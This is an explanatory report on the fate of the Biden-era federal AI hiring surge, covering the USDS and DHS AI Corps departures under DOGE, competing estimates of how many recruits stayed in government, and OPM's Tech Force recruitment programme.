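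In July 2026, OPM issued final rules that move several types of employee appeal from the board to OPM itself (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). The former 18F staff had criticised the plan in their March statement. OPM is one of the agencies they accuse, so if the rules applied to their case, OPM would be judging a complaint about its own conduct.

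### The U.S. Digital Service under DOGE

Trump renamed the U.S. Digital Service the U.S. DOGE Service on 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Biden's AI order. The agency kept the initials USDS. At a meeting the following week, its employees heard that "the agency you joined no longer exists", according to Goldman's (2025) *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*.

The new leaders had already begun interviewing the existing staff. Staff who later resigned said that on 21 January, people wearing White House visitor badges asked them about their technical skills and political loyalties, and that some of the visitors refused to give their names. One employee told Goldman about meeting Steven Davis, a Musk deputy, shortly before the inauguration. The employee had expected technical questions about the tax agency's computers, but Davis asked almost entirely about taxpayer fraud.

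The dismissals came in an unsigned email late on Friday 14 February. It told recipients that "restructuring and changes to USDS's mission" had made their services unnecessary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed*. Agencies elsewhere cited performance instead, in letters that OPM drafted for probationary employees.

Estimates of the number dismissed vary:

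- One employee knew of 29 people.
- Colleagues who resigned later that month put it at about 40.
- One of those dismissed estimated about 50.
- Another told Goldman that she had lost her job along with a third of her colleagues.

The figure of 40 is probably the most reliable, because it came from a group still working in the office eleven days later. The unit had over 200 staff in late 2024, so 40 to 50 dismissals would be a fifth to a quarter of them. A third would be nearly 70 people, unless the speaker meant a third of a smaller group, such as those still there in February.

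Jonathan Kamens, one of the dismissed engineers, believes DOGE chose him because he had publicly endorsed Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. No known selection criteria confirm or refute this.

On 25 February, 21 more employees resigned together, most of them software engineers or product managers. Michigan Public's *21 DOGE staffers resign, saying they won't help 'dismantle' public services* (2025) reported that they wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, saying they could no longer keep their oath to serve the public at the renamed agency. They refused to use their skills to put Americans' data at risk or "dismantle critical public services". They also objected to the January interviews, which they considered a security risk, and to the dismissal of colleagues who had worked on systems for Social Security, veterans and disaster relief. The White House press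 secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied, "Don't let the door kick you on the way out."

Three of those who resigned gave their names and described their work. Anne Marshall, the director of data science and engineering, had held the post for over a year and did not believe DOGE could continue the agency's work. Naveen Eluthesen, an engineer, had helped people keep their health insurance and food assistance. Itir Cole had worked on software for tracking dangerous diseases. Goldman reported that Eluthesen and Cole had each served about a year and a half, so they had probably joined shortly before the surge began.

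Surge recruits were a small minority of the agency's staff. It had one by the end of March 2024 and planned to add seven by August. Those eight would have been about 4% of its staff. If all eight left in February 2025, they would have been about one in eight of the 61 people who were dismissed or resigned, using the lower estimate of dismissals. The agency may have hired more AI specialists after August 2024.

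These departures would have left about 140 of the original staff, but others were preparing to go. One employee, who had been there since 2020, told Goldman he would resign once he finished a project. He was working on it alone because the rest of his team had lost their jobs. He said that when staff asked Stephanie Holmes, who handled personnel matters for DOGE, about future recruitment, she would only encourage them to resign.

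In 2026 Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, said that DOGE's centralised structure had largely dissolved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. He was describing the wider cost-cutting effort, so his remark does not show how many technologists remained in the former Digital Service.

### The DHS AI Corps and deferred resignation

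DHS modelled the AI Corps on the U.S. Digital Service. In January 2025 it had about 50 staff, the number DHS had set out to hire a year earlier.

Six of the first ten recruits listed in Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* had done federal work before. They included a director from the Pentagon's AI office and a former chief technology officer of the U.S. Naval Observatory. The other four came from YouTube, the consultancy PwC, the contractor CACI and a series of health-care startups.

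The Corps soon lost its senior backers. Eric Hysen, the department's chief AI officer, left in January 2025. His successor, David Larrimore, who had helped create the Corps, left on 25 April. That month the department was reportedly looking to cut the Corps, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure*.

Michael Boyce, the first leader of the Corps, has said that nobody was fired during his time there, but that a number of people resigned or took deferred resignation. Employees who took deferred resignation agreed to resign on a later date and stayed on the payroll until then, usually on paid leave. The administration first offered it to most federal employees in late January 2025, with pay through September.

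On 7 April, Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, made a new offer that gave her department's employees one week to choose between deferred resignation, early retirement and a buyout of up to $25,000, according to Axios' *Noem pushes voluntary DHS exits, per email* (2025). Those who chose deferred resignation would get a "brief period" of paid leave, and most would be gone by the end of September. Early retirement generally requires at least 20 years of federal service, and a buyout generally requires at least three. Deferred resignation was the only realistic choice of the three for a Corps member who had come straight from a company in 2024.

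These departures were formally voluntary, but staff had reason to fear a layoff if they stayed. FedScoop's *DOGE reduction-in-force efforts reach Homeland Security* noted that news outlets had reported discussions of staffing cuts at the department the weekend before Noem's email. Boyce's statement that nobody was fired could therefore be true even if the administration drove many people out. Deferred resignation also makes the losses harder to count, because someone who stopped work in April could remain an employee on paper until September and would never be counted as dismissed.

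None of this shows that DHS disbanded the Corps. In early 2026 the Secret Service, which is part of DHS, began recruiting its own AI group, initially with ten members. FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* described the group as modelled on the Corps. The group's organiser, Chris Kraft, had helped set up the Corps while at DHS headquarters. Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency* (2026) referred to what DHS had "sought to accomplish" with the Corps, which suggests that the Corps was no longer very active but doesn't show that DHS formally closed it.

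## How many recruits stayed, and whom the government hired next

Public estimates of the share of surge recruits who stayed in government differ by a factor of nearly four. Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire them, thought in April 2025 that about 10% remained. Kupor, the OPM director, said in December 2025 that about 75 remained, out of a total of about 200 according to news reports.

### The two estimates

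Quirarte had spent years persuading technologists to work for state and federal government before Biden officials hired her in early 2024. According to Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, Quirarte helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year and estimated that about 10% of them (roughly 25 people) were still with the federal government. Other former officials told Bennett that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the recruits, but gave no figures.

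She had planned to stay on under Trump but resigned after 23 days, on about 12 February 2025, when OPM was telling agencies to dismiss probationary employees. Her estimate is therefore presumably based on what she heard from former colleagues over the next two months.

Kupor gave the figure of 75 on 15 December 2025, when he launched Tech Force. The Reuters story, republished by Allwork.Space as *U.S. Government Moves to Hire 1,000 Engineers to Power AI Projects* (2025), took the total of about 200 hires from a 2024 Biden administration statement. That statement was probably the White House (2024) fact sheet of 26 July, which reported "over 200 hires to-date". The share of about 37% therefore combines the Biden administration's count of hires with the Trump administration's count of recruits who stayed. Kupor may have had a different total number of hires in mind.

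The surge kept growing after July. By 30 October 2024 it had brought in over 250 people, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). That figure matches Quirarte's total.

| Estimate | Still in government | Total hired | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirarte, April 2025 | about 25 | about 250 | 10% |
| Kupor, December 2025, with the July 2024 total | about 75 | about 200 | 37.5% |
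| Kupor, December 2025, with the October 2024 total | about 75 | about 250 | 30% |

Even 250 is probably too low for January 2025, because the DHS AI Corps grew from just over 30 members at the end of October to about 50 in January. Adding just those roughly 20 people would lower Kupor's share to about 28%.

### Why the estimates differ

Using the same total for both estimates removes only about a quarter of the gap. Kupor's estimate of the number of recruits still in government remains 50 higher than Quirarte's, although Kupor counted eight months later, when more recruits should have left.

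Reinstatement could account for most of those 50. When Bennett's article appeared in late April 2025, many dismissed employees had been legally reinstated but were on paid leave, so a former colleague could easily have counted them as gone. Most agencies ended up keeping them, so Kupor would have counted them as still employed.

More than 40 of the 70 U.S. Digital Corps fellows who started in August 2024 were to work on AI projects, and GSA dismissed 50 to 55 of the 70 in February 2025. If it dismissed AI fellows at the same rate as the others, about 30 surge recruits lost their jobs and probably got them back. Other agencies would have needed to bring back more than 20 to close the gap, because some recruits were leaving through deferred resignation in the same months.

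Quirarte and Kupor may also have counted different kinds of people. The task force's category went well beyond engineers. Bennett used the term "AI technology experts", and the White House used "AI practitioners". Kupor's definition is unknown. The task force kept the count until Trump revoked the order that created it. Job titles alone would not identify everyone on its list, because a personnel database would list a privacy lawyer hired to review AI systems the same way as any other government lawyer.

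Some departures had nothing to do with the cuts. The task force expected 34 Presidential Innovation Fellows, about 14% of a total of 250 recruits, to start one-year posts by August 2024. They would have left government by December 2025 under any president unless they renewed or found another federal job.

### The Digital Corps as a check

The 71 Digital Corps fellows who graduated in July 2026 were still in their fellowships when Kupor spoke. If nearly all of them came from the 2024 cohort, and fellows on AI projects were as likely to finish as the rest, this programme alone still had about 40 surge recruits in December 2025, more than Quirarte's estimate for the whole surge. Her 10% figure may have been a fair impression of how many were at work in April, but it is too low for the end of the year.

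Kupor's figure may also be too low, depending on whether he included the fellows. If he did, about 35 of the other 210 recruits remained, or 17%. If he used the July 2024 list, he would have missed the fellows, who started that August, and the true number would be about 115 out of 250, or 46%. On these assumptions, between 30% and 46% of surge recruits were still in government at the end of 2025.

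The weakest assumption is that the graduates came from a single cohort. Kuang, the programme's director, mentioned the community that fellows had created "across their cohorts", so the class may have been mixed. In the extreme case, all 48 members of the 2023 cohort graduated a year late, and only 23 of the graduates came from the 2024 cohort. About 13 of those 23 would have worked on AI, so Quirarte's figure could then be correct. But nothing suggests that the 2023 fellows finished late as a group.

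Even a 46% retention rate would be low compared with the Digital Corps, where GSA reported that 97% of the 2022 cohort stayed for the full two years. That is a high standard for comparison, because the programme leads to a permanent job and many surge appointments did not.

### Departures and job listings

OPM's workforce data cover far more people than the surge's recruits. Defense One's *After pushing thousands of federal tech workers to leave last year* (2026) reported that 19,519 technology employees left between 20 January and 31 December 2025. They worked in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications. The net loss was 17,228, which implies that agencies took on about 2,300 people in these occupations.

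Agencies therefore replaced about 12% of the technologists who left. Across the whole government, Fortune (2026) reported 386,826 departures and about 122,000 arrivals from January 2025 to January 2026, a replacement rate of 32%.

Layoffs removed only about 450 of the technologists, though that figure probably leaves out dismissed probationary employees, whom agencies removed under a different procedure. Many others retired, resigned or took deferred resignation. The administration has stressed that layoffs caused few of its workforce losses, but many former employees dispute that they left voluntarily. Some told Defense One that their workplaces had become toxic, or that they had faced a layoff if they refused deferred resignation. The first deferred resignation email, sent to staff in January 2025, included the warning that "we cannot give you full assurance regarding the certainty of your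 position".

Defense One reported that these losses had stalled the overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed the modernisation of tax systems. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said there had been no major system failures across the board.

These figures help little in counting surge recruits. Even if all 250 had left, they would have equalled little more than 1% of the technology departures. Many would not have been included in that total, because OPM's five occupations exclude the lawyers, economists and programme managers whom the task force counted.

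Job listings come closer to measuring demand for AI skills. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report by the think tank Brookings, counted 318 federal listings that specified AI capabilities in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. It found only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to its publication in April 2026. The monthly average fell from about 27 in 2024 to about 10, although the report describes the two groups of listings slightly differently, and they may not cover exactly the same jobs.

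Even at their 2024 peak, AI listings made up only about 8% of the year's technical listings, and just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical listings agencies had posted since 2016. About a third of the AI listings used faster hiring procedures, compared with 17% of other technical listings, so agencies seem to have used the authorities OPM gave them.

Job listings cannot be used to count AI hires, because one shared announcement can fill dozens of posts, and Brookings found that some recent listings for jobs in AI adoption did not mention AI. The listings also do not show who stayed. Brookings concluded that it was unclear how many of the new AI staff the government had lost because they were easier to remove.

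### Tech Force

The administration began its own recruitment drive, Tech Force, less than a year after it ended the surge. OPM described it as a cross-government programme to recruit engineers, data scientists and technology leaders, and tied it to Trump's aim of leading the world in AI. The goal was to hire a first cohort of about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Kupor wanted the first engineers in place by 31 March 2026.

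Tech Force pay is high for junior federal staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* gave $150,000 to $200,000, while Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* gave $135,000 to $195,000. Tech Force recruits enter at grade 14 of the main federal pay scale. Digital Corps fellows enter at grade 9, with a starting salary of $86,000 in Washington, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). A person familiar with Tech Force said its applicants lacked the experience usual at grade 14 and the effect on their colleagues' morale was unclear.

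OPM named 29 companies as initial partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI. By May 2026 there were about 40. The companies offer training and mentoring, and have promised to consider Tech Force alumni for jobs. They also lend experienced managers, who take unpaid leave to become federal employees and can keep their company shares.

Rob Shriver, who led OPM at the end of the Biden administration, asked what rules would prevent conflicts of interest. Kupor replied that OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues". In March 2026 the Justice Department approved the plan to let managers keep unvested stock awards.

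Tech Force differs from the surge in several ways:

- **Recruitment:** OPM tests and screens applicants centrally and then offers agencies shared lists of candidates. Under the surge, most agencies recruited for themselves.
- **Roles:** Tech Force wants software engineers, data and cybersecurity specialists, and technical project managers. The surge also sought lawyers and social scientists to deal with the effects of AI.
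- **Length of service:** Tech Force terms are temporary, and OPM does not necessarily expect recruits to stay. The surge used both permanent and temporary appointments.

In Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), Kupor presented direct employment by agencies as new, but most surge recruits had also joined agencies directly. Direct employment does distinguish Tech Force from the Digital Corps, whose fellows work for GSA.

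Agencies pay for their Tech Force recruits, and the programme has no dedicated funding from Congress. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis by a legal research group, warned that this could delay hiring. It cited the Presidential Management Fellows, an older programme for graduates that also relied on agencies to hire from a central list. In the ten years before that programme closed in 2025, about half of its finalists never got a federal job.

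Tech Force had a similar problem at first. It had received 6,000 applications by early 2026, and OPM was offering agencies more than 700 candidates by mid-April. On 2 June, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available from Tech Force and other programmes. Very few had started work:

| Date in 2026 | Hired | Started work |
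|---|---|---|
| Late May | 180 to 200 | about 10 |
| June | no figure | about 60 |
| About 1 July | 125 | no figure |
| 17 November | no figure | about 500 |

The July figure, which an OPM spokesperson gave to NOTUS, is lower than the May figure, probably because the spokesperson was counting people who had started work. The May figure included people who had accepted jobs but were waiting for background checks. This explanation fits FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026), in which the program's director, Kevin Hennecken, expected more than 100 to have started by the end of June.

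In the latest count, Kupor said on 17 November that "just about 500 engineers" were working at agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the target, almost eight months after the date he had set for the first arrivals. It is also about twice as many people as the surge hired in its first year, though not all of these engineers work on AI. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that the programme would reach its goal.

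Officials have blamed federal hiring procedures for the delays. Kupor said personnel offices were confused about which rules applied and were not used to hiring from central lists. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, pointed to the time needed to bring in recruits after selecting them. Pete Waterman, who runs GSA's security programme for cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He spent time on administrative leave because of the post. Agencies that used the surge's direct-hire authority did not have to apply that preference.

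OPM has since added recruitment for particular departments. NASA Force began in March 2026, and *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reported the start of a Defense Department version on 30 June. Kupor promised more in November. In August, OPM set a governmentwide goal that at least 33% of hires from outside government should be early in their careers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026).

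GSA continued to recruit more experienced people through the Presidential Innovation Fellows. The 17 fellows in its 2026 class have one-year posts at agencies including the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* described plans to train Veterans Affairs staff to use AI and to speed up infrastructure permits with AI tools. Surge recruits had also worked on AI for permitting, according to the White House's July 2024 fact sheet.

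### Is Tech Force replacing the people who left?

Former officials told Bennett that agencies were looking for the same experience they had just let go. When Tech Force began, Donald Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, said the government needed technologists partly because DOGE had driven some out. The think tank Brookings argued in *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) that the cuts had removed the people working to introduce AI. It called the new hiring "helpful but ultimately insufficient" because agencies also need permanent technical staff.

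According to Defense One, Kupor responded that agencies had been short of important technical skills for years before Trump returned to office. He has also said that Tech Force is "totally unrelated" to DOGE and denied that news of layoffs had hurt recruitment.

The shortage of AI staff is older than the cuts. Civilian agencies reported it to Biden's task force in April 2024, and the surge never ended it. But that shortage does not explain why the government needed to recruit so many technologists in 2026, after a net loss of more than 17,000 in 2025. The 500 people in Tech Force equal about 3% of that loss.

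The case for calling it replacement is strongest for young engineers. GSA dismissed most of the newest fellows in the Digital Corps, its programme for them, and recruited no new class in 2025. Across the government, the share of employees under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9% in 2025, according to Max Stier, who leads the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that supports the federal workforce. OPM then created a better-paid programme for the same age group. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, noted that the Biden administration had also used Kupor's recruiting methods, such as job advertisements shared between agencies.

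Stier also sees a large overlap between Tech Force and the old U.S. Digital Service, which had about 50 staff by December 2025, down from over 200 a year earlier. NOTUS reported that the older office is recruiting again too. Stier fears that the administration will fill such posts with loyalists instead of non-partisan experts. According to the Tech Force website, the programme has no political mission.

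Tech Force is a poor substitute for other parts of the surge. LawAI found that the programme concentrates on modernising old computer systems, and that its list of projects does not explicitly include evaluating or monitoring AI. Tech Force also has no obvious place for the civil rights lawyers and economists Biden's task force wanted.

Tech Force also does little to bring back the people who lost their jobs. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for other government jobs they qualify for, but Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that this rule does not apply to Tech Force because of the hiring authority it uses. They can still apply, but OPM has not published how many of Tech Force's 500 engineers had worked for the government before.
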